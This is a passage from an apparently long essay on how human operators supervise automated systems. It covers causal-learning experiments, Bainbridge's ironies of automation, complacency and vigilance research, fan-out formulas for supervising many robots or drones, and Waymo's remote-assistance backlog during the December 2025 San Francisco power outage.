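| Same, for an ideal observer of the same events | 93% | 98% |
| Events per second | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Average number of clicks | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Average wait between clicks | 5.5 s | 9.4 s |

The ideal observer is a computer calculation that finds the best possible conclusion from the events each participant produced. Its high scores mean that participants had nearly always generated enough evidence but could not work through it. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of events, because any of several earlier events might have caused each one. In one example from Gong and colleagues, six events have twelve possible explanations even if the structure is known, and a handful more events can raise that number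 into the millions.

The participants seem to have sensed this. When the system contained loops, they clicked less and waited longer, and they tended to click when few effects were still to come. Those who did best produced evidence that was informative but not crowded. An operator in the middle of a plant failure cannot control the pace of evidence this way, because the next alarm will come whether or not the operator has understood the last one.

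In a second experiment, 95 people could also block a circle, which kept it from lighting up or passing anything on. They judged 65 percent of pairs correctly on devices without loops and 52 percent on devices with them. The extra control brought no obvious improvement, although this set included some more densely linked devices. On devices with no links, clicking a circle lit only that circle, yet participants still got 23 percent of pairs wrong.

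### How an indirect link comes to look direct

The operator whose drawing scored a d′ of 1.7 had added three false arrows: P→A, P→B and A→B. These arrows represent two kinds of error, and participants in Gong and colleagues' first experiment made both.

When one circle activated a second and the second a third, 15 percent of participants added a direct link from the first to the third. In chains of four, 8 to 13 percent added each possible shortcut. Gong and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people judge each pair of parts by itself. The power supply and line B look linked when judged this way, because the line stops after every power failure. The students who watched rocket tests made a similar error when they chose a diagram with a direct arrow from temperature to launch.

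To see that the direct link from the power supply to line B (P→B) is superfluous, the operator has to hold the cooling between them steady. Lagnado and Sloman give the example of someone who gets headaches after drinking wine and wonders whether the wine causes them directly or only by blurring their vision. The drinker can test this by drinking wine with both eyes closed. If no headache comes, the blurred vision was probably responsible. In the factory, the operator could keep the cooling going with a mobile generator during a planned power shutdown. If line B keeps running, it does not need the power supply directly. To run the same test on line A, the operator would also have to keep the network up, because a power failure reaches line A through both the cooling and the network.

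Even without a generator, an operator could use timing to tell whether a line stopped because it lost its own feed or because it lost its cooling. Losing its feed would stop the line at once, whereas losing its cooling would stop it only after some minutes. But an operator who is busy with alarms may remember that the lines stopped and forget when. Gong and colleagues' devices offered a further clue, because a circle linked to the same cause both directly and indirectly would normally light up twice. The lines don't offer this clue, because a line that has already stopped cannot stop again.

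A breakdown can also mislead. Waldmann and Hagmayer list three conditions that make an intervention trustworthy: it must set the state of one thing regardless of its usual causes, be unconnected to other causes of the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the thing it sets. A burst cooling pipe comes close to meeting these conditions, but a fire in the duct that holds both the main power cables and the lines' separate feed does not, because it cuts both at once. An operator who experienced that fire would have seen the power fail and both lines stop immediately, just as they would if P→A and P→B were real.

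An operator could wrongly infer that line B depends on line A (A→B) from the order in which they fail. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, 18 percent of participants mistook a common cause with two effects for a chain, linking the effects in the order in which they lit up. Nobody mistook the three-circle chain for a common cause. If line A overheats slightly before line B whenever the cooling fails, an operator may well conclude that A's overheating causes B's. Stopping line A alone would correct the error in a few minutes.

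### Learning from systems that rarely fail

In the experiments, something informative happened every few seconds or on every trial. We can only infer how people learn when such events almost never happen. Suppose each of the factory's six systems breaks down by itself once in two years, and five operators share the shifts equally. The factory then has three breakdowns a year, and each operator is on duty for 0.6 of them. At this rate, an operator would need more than eighty years to see as many events as Lagnado and Sloman's students saw in one task. Each operator would be on duty for a power failure, the only breakdown that would reveal both P→C and P→N, about once in ten years.

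Good automation makes dependencies even harder to see. If a reserve pump with its own battery starts whenever the power dips, the cooling stays steady and line B keeps running. The network may still go down, but the log will show no relation between the power supply and the cooling. An operator who trusts the log will conclude that the two are unrelated, although the cooling will fail if the power dips when the battery is flat.

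For these reasons, people who seldom intervene probably learn most of what they know about dependencies from instruction and have few chances to correct it. It is uncertain how far the experiments support this, because their participants were students, children and members of the public who spent minutes with systems of a few parts. Trained operators know far more about how pumps and power supplies work, which should help them rule out many false dependencies before they see a fault. But they also face many more possible dependencies, and alarms that arrive faster than anyone can interpret them.

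Even in a year with few interventions, maintenance can show operators which systems depend on which. When technicians shut down line A to replace a bearing, for example, they stop one system at a time the operator knows in advance and for a reason unrelated to the other systems. If line B's display doesn't change over the next few minutes, the operator can rule out that B depends on A. Operators on other shifts miss this chance unless a colleague tells them what happened or they see something similar in a drill.

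## Why does the mental model deteriorate while everything runs well?

An operator's mental model can deteriorate in three ways during a long quiet period. State knowledge goes out of date within minutes, because attention drifts away from displays that hardly change. Structural knowledge fades over months or years, because the operator has no occasion to use it. Engineers also modify the systems, so a model that used to be correct stops matching them.

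Suppose the factory's power supply fails after two quiet years. The operator may not know that the cooling switched to its reserve pump this morning, may have forgotten that the network needs the power supply, and may never have heard that line B now has its own cooling unit. Checking the cooling display would have revealed the switch, and a drill would have reminded the operator that the network needs the power supply. Neither would have revealed line B's new cooling unit unless someone had updated the display or the drill.

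### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She describes a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

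Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. If the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was too strong. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

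Operators need to understand the process well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge argues that monitoring weakens this knowledge because people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees will not understand much of it or remember it for long.

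Working storage, as Bainbridge calls it, is close to state knowledge but contains more than current readings. An operator who controls a process by hand also remembers predictions and decisions that will be useful later. In the factory, such an operator might remember that line A will need new settings at two o'clock and that the cooling can't take extra load before then. This information takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

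According to Bainbridge, people can't watch an almost unchanging display attentively for more than about half an hour, so closer monitoring would not solve the problem. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer is faster than the operator and uses more factors, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

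These problems may take a generation to appear. Many operators of automated plants in the early 1980s had previously controlled them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. If she is right, a good safety record in the first years after automation is weak evidence of how well the next generation of operators will cope.

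Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because infrequent alarms give them little practice. In a five-page paper, Bainbridge draws on other people's studies and on experience in industry to explain why their knowledge should fade, but does not measure how much fades or how fast.

### State knowledge goes out of date

The half-hour limit comes from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to miss more rare signals the longer they keep watch. Researchers have since observed it in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that when an automated system failed only once, people monitoring it were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early on.

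Operators can also look at a display and fail to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task partly or fully automated by an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If so, telling operators to watch more carefully may not help much.

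Brain research suggests another reason why watching differs from doing. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people pressed the wrong button in simple reaction tasks. In an early experiment, participants corrected all their own errors without anyone pointing them out. Later recordings showed a distinctive electrical signal in the brain about a tenth of a second after an error. Researchers know much less about how people detect errors made by a machine they supervise. Somon and colleagues propose that similar brain processes are involved, but say the cognitive effects of supervision are still unclear.

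People can miss what automation is doing after only a few minutes of supervising it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks to do at once: keeping a moving target centered with a joystick, watching four meters and managing fuel. Eighteen of them completed four rounds, each with ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated and another ten minutes of manual work. During the automated periods, the software occasionally let the target drift or responded late. Participants reported 50 percent of these irregularities in the target task, 40 percent of those in the meter task and 25 percent of those in the fuel task.

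After ten minutes, the participants had incomplete knowledge of the automated task's state, but they had kept their skill. Their performance showed no lasting drop when they took the task back. The percentages probably understate what they noticed, because they had to remember the irregularities until afterwards. The researchers avoided asking after every period so that nobody would search too hard for irregularities. Each percentage also comes from only six people.

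Automation can also hide a change from an operator who is paying attention. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. The automation compensates for a developing fault, so the readings stay normal until it can't compensate any further. Suppose the factory's cooling pump runs at 60 percent of its capacity, and a growing leak forces it to use another 5 percentage points each day. The temperature stays the same for eight days, then starts to rise once the pump reaches its limit. The failure looks sudden to an operator who watches only the temperature, although the fault is more than a week old.

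State knowledge includes what the automation has been told to do. A presentation by SA Technologies on situation awareness gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the aircraft followed their instruction while they expected it to do something else.

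### When does less checking become complacency?

An operator who trusts a reliable system will check it less often, and this may be sensible. It becomes complacency when the operator checks less often than the system's reliability warrants. To tell the difference, we need to know roughly how often the operator should check.

Suppose an operator checks the network display every T minutes. Each check takes c minutes away from other work. Silent faults occur at a rate of r per minute, and every minute that one goes unnoticed creates L minutes of extra work. A fault lasts T/2 minutes on average before the next check, so the total cost per minute is:

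c/T + r × L × T/2.

More frequent checks raise the left-hand term and lower the right-hand one. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c / (rL)).

If a check takes half a minute, each minute a fault goes unnoticed creates ten minutes of work, and a fault occurs every 1,000 minutes on average, the operator should check every 10 minutes. If faults are a hundred times rarer, about one every ten weeks of continuous running, the best interval is 100 minutes. An operator who checks every 100 minutes in that case is not complacent, but their knowledge of the network will be 50 minutes old on average. The calculation includes the benefit of finding faults sooner but leaves out the benefit of already knowing what the other systems are doing when a fault appears, which would justify more frequent checks.

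In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested whether people adjust their monitoring to the automation's reliability. They used the same flight simulation with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Participants did the target and fuel tasks by hand while the software monitored the four meters and corrected malfunctions. Whenever the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. Each ten-minute period contained 16 malfunctions.

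| Condition | Malfunctions corrected by the software | Malfunctions left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate periods | 7 and 2 in alternate periods |

After the fourth period, participants whose software varied in reliability detected more than 80 percent of the malfunctions left to them. Those whose software stayed equally reliable throughout detected far fewer. When the researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, this second group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the first.

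Operators' detection was similarly poor whether the constant software missed two or seven of the sixteen malfunctions in each period. Software that misses seven warrants close attention, so the low-reliability group fits the definition of complacency well. They watched the meters less but did not do measurably better than the others on the target and fuel tasks. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed opinion of automation that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it.

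Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using two experiments and 40 participants. The difference in failure detection between constant and variable reliability emerged after about twenty minutes. It did not appear when participants only had to watch the meters, a task in which they detected failures very well. Competing work therefore seems necessary for this kind of complacency, at least when failures are as frequent as they were here. Vigilance might still decline over a longer watch with rarer failures.

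Training may not prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The factory's operator has more reason than these participants to form a fixed opinion of the automation, because it almost never fails and so its performance hardly varies.

Distracted operators can still perform well. Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for hours with very little to do. The participants were distracted for much of the time, including some of the best performers, who apparently did well because they kept switching their attention back to the vehicles. For an operator who rarely intervenes, the length of each distraction may therefore matter more than the total time spent distracted.

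### Structural knowledge fades without use

Everyday work refreshes only part of an operator's structural knowledge. When the factory's operator stops both lines for cleaning, packaging runs out of goods, which reminds the operator that packaging depends on both lines. Nothing similar reminds the operator that the network needs the power supply. If Bainbridge is right about memory, operators will first forget the dependencies that matter only in rare failures.

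The operator is also unlikely to notice the loss, because the factory can run for years without the operator having to explain why the cooling and the network might fail together.

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and understanding to deteriorate. When Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out the next navigation step. They also had trouble recognizing failed instruments. If operators in other industries are similar, a test of manual skill could miss a more serious loss of cognitive skill.

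High levels of automation also make it harder to see which parts of a plant affect one another. Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, observed turbine operators training in a Swedish nuclear plant simulator and interviewed seven of them. The operators could start the turbine by operating the components themselves, by letting the automation perform one sequence at a time and approving the next, or by letting it run all the sequences.

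The operators found it easiest to follow the process when they worked by hand. They read the procedure before each action, so they knew what to expect and could connect the result with what they had just done. In full automatic mode, they could lose track of the sequences. They had difficulty telling which components the automation was acting on, and if a fault stopped it, finding the cause could take a long time. Most of the information they needed was on other panels, in computers or in paper diagrams.

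However, the operators thought manual work increased the risk of mistakes, and mentioned "tunnel vision", concentrating so hard on a procedure that they lost sight of the rest of the plant. They preferred to approve one sequence at a time, which let them use the automation's speed and still check each result. These are the opinions of seven people, and Andersson did not test whether this method gave them a better mental model.

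The career path Andersson describes may protect against some of the loss. Control room operators often started as field technicians and spent years among the pumps and valves, learning what the equipment does and where it is. That experience gives them structural knowledge that doesn't depend on frequent faults. Operators who have only seen the plant through its displays don't have that experience to draw on.

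### The systems change while the model stays the same

Even an operator with perfect memory will have an outdated mental model if the system changes and they don't update it, an error Moray described. Andersson notes that nuclear operators have to keep adapting their understanding as engineers change the plant's configuration.

Suppose an operator once drew all seven of the factory's arrows correctly. Engineers then give line B its own cooling unit and connect the line to the network so that its settings are easier to update. These changes remove the arrow C→B and add N→B. If the operator draws the old diagram again, six of its seven arrows are still right, but C→B is now false and N→B is missing. This gives a d′ of about 2.8, compared with 1.7 for the drawing we scored earlier.

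The two errors could lead to wrong decisions despite the good score. If the cooling fails, the operator will shut down line B for no reason. If the network sends faulty settings, the operator will inspect line A's goods and let line B keep spoiling its own. An examiner who still uses the old answer key would give the drawing a perfect score.

An outdated mental model can be more dangerous than a forgotten one. An operator who can't remember whether line B needs the network may look it up, but one who remembers that it doesn't has no reason to check, even if the line has since changed. Refresher training helps only if the trainers know about the change. Otherwise, it gives the operator more practice with the wrong model.

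### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If operators lose knowledge because the automation does their work, more automation should make them worse at handling its failures. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for the amount of work the machines do. The degree is low if the automation only collects and displays information, higher if it recommends an action, and highest if it chooses and carries out the action.

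According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, researchers expected a higher degree of automation to improve normal performance and reduce workload, but to leave the operator less aware and less skilled when the automation breaks down. An intermediate degree would then be the best compromise, because the operator still does some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels in a simulated control task. But few studies had tested the trade-off systematically, and their results were mixed.

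In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found support for the trade-off. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in normal conditions and worse after a failure. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this pattern among licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulations. They questioned whether a trade-off found mainly in simple laboratory tasks applies to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiments had not properly tested the predicted effect.

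Both sets of results could be correct. Licensed operators have had years of instruction, while most laboratory participants have had only a short practice session. Participants have to learn how the system works during the experiment, and automation that does the work for them takes away that chance. Trained operators already have structural knowledge and may lose only state knowledge, which they can recover if they have time to look at the displays. Control room operators also work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed.

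However, a study can miss a real effect. Licensed operators are scarce, and with few participants, individual differences can hide a moderate effect. An experiment with obvious failures could also miss the situations where a high degree of automation does the most harm. Everyone knows something is wrong when the automation stops and sounds an alarm, but only someone who understands the situation will object when it keeps running and chooses a wrong action.

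Older studies that Bainbridge reviews also have mixed results. In one, manual control was better when people had a single thing to control, but an autopilot was better in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. In another, pilots reported that with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have freed them to think then. Whether automation weakens the operator's understanding seems to depend partly on how the operator uses the time it saves.

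Even if the trade-off is real, less automation may not be better overall. Suppose more automation saves the factory ten hours of minor stoppages a year but adds twenty hours to a major failure that happens once every five years. Over five years the factory still gains thirty hours. If the major failure can injure someone, that risk also has to be weighed against the hours gained.

### What railway signallers do

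*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a field study of British railway signallers, found that those who intervened less tended to understand the automation better, the opposite of what a simple account of deterioration would predict. The signallers supervised Automatic Route Setting, which sets the tracks for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its decisions from experience. They can set a route before the system does or prevent it from acting on part of the track.

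The researchers observed 21 experienced signallers at eight workstations in four control centers. They recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes during the late-afternoon traffic. Three signallers happened to be observed twice, so there were 24 sessions in total.

| Activity | Average share of the time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
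| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

Planning, communication and, at one center, watching level crossings took up the rest of the signallers' time. Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently, even with nearly identical traffic. They also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared those who intervened most with those who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, and made the same comparison for monitoring and quiet time.

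Signallers who intervened less trusted the system more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Those with more quiet time were more likely to find the system easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were unsure. The amount of monitoring made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

One explanation is that signallers intervene less because they already understand the system. A signaller who can predict that it will handle a late train correctly doesn't need to intervene and can safely talk to a colleague, while one who finds it unpredictable steps in more often to be sure. All the signallers had at least five years of experience with the system, so they may have learned how it behaves long before the study. The study compares people at one point in time, so it can't show whether a signaller's understanding fades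 after months of intervening less.

The signallers also intervened far more often than operators whose systems rarely need help. Interventions took up 9 percent of the 90 minutes and typically lasted about eight seconds, so there were roughly sixty of them. None of the signallers left the workstation for as long as three minutes. They tended to sit up and watch closely between interventions and sit back at quieter times. They often intervened after sitting back, so they must still have been taking in information. They therefore had plenty of opportunities to keep both kinds of knowledge fresh.

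The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The analysis included 19 signallers, and each comparison involved fewer. If the researchers compared all 19 ratings for all three activities, they made 57 comparisons and would expect about three significant differences by chance. They found nine. Seven of these related to intervention, and all seven were in the same direction. But a signaller's answers to similar statements are likely to be related, so the seven differences are not independent evidence.

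The study's main weakness is that the signallers rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. A signaller who was confident in a wrong model of the system would also report understanding it well, intervene rarely and feel comfortable looking away. The researchers could have identified such signallers by asking all of them to predict which route the system would set next.

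## How many systems can one person supervise?

Researchers often answer this question with fan-out, the estimated number of systems one operator can handle at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) applies the measure to robots and finds that it rises if each robot runs longer without attention or needs less help at a time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run acceptably without the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) use it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* to measure how autonomous a robot is. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to bring the system back to acceptable performance.

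Suppose a warehouse robot runs for 10 minutes by itself and then needs one minute of help. It takes up one minute of the operator's time in every eleven, so eleven such robots would take up all of it. In general, each system uses the share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

In the formula NT/IT + 1, NT/IT is the number of robots that can run by themselves while the operator helps one, and the 1 is the robot being helped.

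An operator with eleven of these robots would never have a free moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) report in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that several studies found people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seven robots would keep the operator busy 64 percent of the time and eight 73 percent, so seven would be a more sensible number. Eleven also works only if the robots need help in strict rotation, because when two need it in the same minute, one has to wait.

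### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot in the example waits one minute before the operator starts to help it, fan-out falls from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second kind of delay to a loss of situation awareness, and say it can last from seconds to minutes. This delay raises WT. Once the operator has noticed, the vehicle still waits while he or she works out what is wrong and what to do, but the formula counts this as interaction time (IT). If the operator in the example needed two minutes instead of one to understand and solve each problem, fan-out would fall further, from 6 to about 4.

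The formula counts every minute a vehicle waits as if the operator had spent it on that vehicle. This is strict, because the operator is usually helping another vehicle during that time. With six robots in the example, the operator would be busy only half the time. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. Their caution makes sense for drones, where a long wait alone can cause the mission to fail.

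Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulated mission against enemy air defenses, in which each participant supervised four identical, independent drones. Including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because of the time people took to notice that a drone needed them. With a highly automated system, which acted unless the operator vetoed its decision, the reduction was still 36 percent. More automation shortened the queue, but people still had to notice problems. Nobody supervised more than four drones, so the capacities are calculations that the experiment did not check directly.

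Neglect time also depends on the operator's mental model, because an operator who isn't waiting for an alarm has to judge when to return to each robot. If a robot can run alone for ten minutes, an operator who expects it to last 20 will leave it stuck for ten. An operator who expects only five minutes will keep checking robots that don't need attention, which leaves time to supervise fewer of them.

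### The number depends on the task

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of this disagreement to studies that mixed monitoring with direct interaction. A person who only has to notice problems can supervise more vehicles than one who also has to fix them.

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied supervising and controlling as separate tasks, with experienced military drone operators. Supervising meant checking each drone's technical condition, such as its engine and communications. Controlling meant directing its mission and camera.

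In the supervising study, five operators began with five drones and a paper checklist. They could see the data for only one drone at a time and had to compare each reading with its permitted range, which took five minutes per drone. Within an hour they found the work exhausting, and they could not imagine adding a sixth drone. The researchers then changed the display in several steps:

| Display | Drones supervised | What changed |
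|---|---|---|
| One drone at a time, paper checklist | 5 | Operators noticed most faults late |
| All drones at once, with warnings for abnormal readings | 5, then 10 | They noticed most faults within about 5 seconds |
| One symbol per drone on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 15–17 | They noticed a drone off its route in 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes |
| Graphs of how each reading had changed | up to 10 | They usually found the source of a fault in under 5 minutes instead of about 13 |

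The first changes helped operators notice faults but not explain them. With 15 drones on the map, operators still took about 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. The graphs made diagnosis much faster, but operators then spent more of their attention on it and could supervise only ten drones. These operators could therefore check 15 drones for faults, but they could have explained the faults of far fewer.

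Controlling drones was harder still. In a second study, ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and search a shoreline. Three completed the scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up. In a later study, operators with software aids could control three drones, but those who had four felt lost, and some ignored the fourth.

These results come from small groups of experienced men. The same five people took part in every version of the supervising study, with at least a month between versions, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain why the number fell when the graphs were added.

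One person can supervise many more systems when the automation steers and the operator only plans. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment with simulated cruise missiles in which performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared quickly or slowly. Average workload doesn't show short bursts of intense work, which often follow long quiet periods for military operators, according to the paper. During these bursts, operators must take in a new situation and make urgent decisions at the same time.

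### Too few vehicles

Bogg and Birrell had 24 participants watch between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting based on the English city of Coventry. The participants only had to decide which vehicles might need manual intervention and hand those over to a separate remote operator.

Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. Participants could handle temporary surges of up to nine without a significant drop in performance. With only three vehicles, they tended to micromanage, often handing over a vehicle because they wrongly thought it needed manual intervention.

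The fan-out formula does not predict this, because under it fewer vehicles always mean less waiting. Underload, having too little to do, may explain it. The needless handovers would add work for the remote operator who receives them. But participants in an experiment know that something is likely to happen soon, so five may not be the best number for someone who watches for weeks without an incident.

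Fifteen people recruited at the truck maker Scania supervised ten simulated driverless trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They kept the trucks evenly spaced, approved routes around obstacles and sometimes drove a truck by remote control. Several said they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else was going on, but they worried about problems with several trucks at once. Switching between tasks bothered them less than the researchers had expected.

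Several participants missed alarms and wanted help deciding which alarm to deal with first. That decision depends on how a fault affects other trucks as well as on the condition of the truck itself. A truck that breaks down at the entrance to a hub quickly delays the trucks behind it, while one with the same fault in a parking bay may not delay any others. Roadworks slowed the trucks without triggering any alarm and were harder to diagnose. These are impressions from participants with fifteen minutes of training, most of whom worked on developing automated or remotely operated vehicles.

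### Why fan-out fails for dependent systems

The fan-out formula assumes that the systems are independent, but in our six-system factory, one system's neglect time can depend on the others. Line B might run for months without attention, but it stops running acceptably soon after the cooling fails. Interaction time can also depend on other systems, because an operator may have to check the cooling and the network before restarting line A.

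Dependencies can also reduce the work, because one repair to the cooling gets both lines and the packaging going again. But the operator saves that work only by recognizing the common cause, so the number of systems a person can supervise depends partly on how well they know the dependencies.

Suppose one operator is responsible for 40 driverless vehicles. Each vehicle needs help in 1 percent of minutes, and each problem takes one minute to solve. Neglect time is then 99 minutes and interaction time is one minute, so fan-out is 99/1 + 1 = 100, and 40 vehicles look like a comfortable load.

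If the vehicles need help independently of each other, the load is comfortable. No vehicle needs help in about 67 percent of minutes (0.99⁴⁰). Two or more need help in about 6 percent of minutes, and three or more in less than 1 percent.

Suppose instead that one common cause affects all 40 vehicles in the same minute, once every 100 minutes. Each vehicle still needs help 1 percent of the time and the operator gets the same total number of requests, but now the first vehicle gets help at once and the last waits 39 minutes.

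| | Independent problems | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests per minute | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fan-out without waiting time | 100 | 100 |
| Minutes with no new request | 67% | 99% |
| Average wait | about 20 seconds | 19.5 minutes |
| Fan-out with waiting time | about 76 | about 6 |

Including the waiting time reveals the difference only if someone has measured the wait during a common-cause event, when a single cause makes several vehicles need help at once. A company that measures it over several ordinary weeks will find almost no waiting and conclude that one operator can safely take on more vehicles.

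Hiring more operators is expensive. Eight operators could clear the 40 requests in five minutes, but they would have nothing to do for the other 95 minutes. Alternatively, one operator could solve the problem for all 40 vehicles at once. If they all stopped because of the same closed bridge, the operator can send them all the same detour. But someone first has to recognize that the requests have a common cause, which is difficult when seeing only one request at a time.

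### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its statement *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants answer requests from individual vehicles but do not otherwise monitor them. The vehicle's software keeps control of the driving and can reject their advice.

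In a letter to a US senator, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara (2026), explained that assistants work from a common pool. An exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant can take a request from any other vehicle, though some requests go only to assistants with the right certification. Vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an assistant answers. Waymo plans its staffing from past request volumes by city and time of day, and from the number of trips and miles it expects.

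A shared pool of assistants is efficient when requests are independent, because one city can be busy while another is quiet. But the assistants don't know the system's current state when a request arrives, so the screen has to show it. Planning from past demand also works only if future demand is similar.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, the vehicle then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request.

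Waymo detected some failed traffic signals from noon, and for several hours its vehicles crossed the intersections without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some vehicles stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its vehicles or recall them to their depots.

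Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the outage, describes "a concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Unlike the 40 vehicles in the example, a taxi that had received an answer could send a new request at the next dark signal. Waymo's accounts do not give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't calculate how far demand exceeded the assistants' capacity.

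According to the filing, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total does not measure the effect of the dark signals alone.

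The outage also overloaded Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Reply Comments* (2026), city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, so dispatchers who could have reported where vehicles were blocking the road were kept waiting. A stopped Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests had also slowed answers on the hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

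In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free certain vehicles first. He argues that this is hard if the company treats each vehicle as independent. He also speculates, without inside knowledge of Waymo's system, that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would have.

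Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's timeline partly supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. But the cars' cautious programming also contributed, because it generated a large number of separate confirmation requests during a single power failure. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

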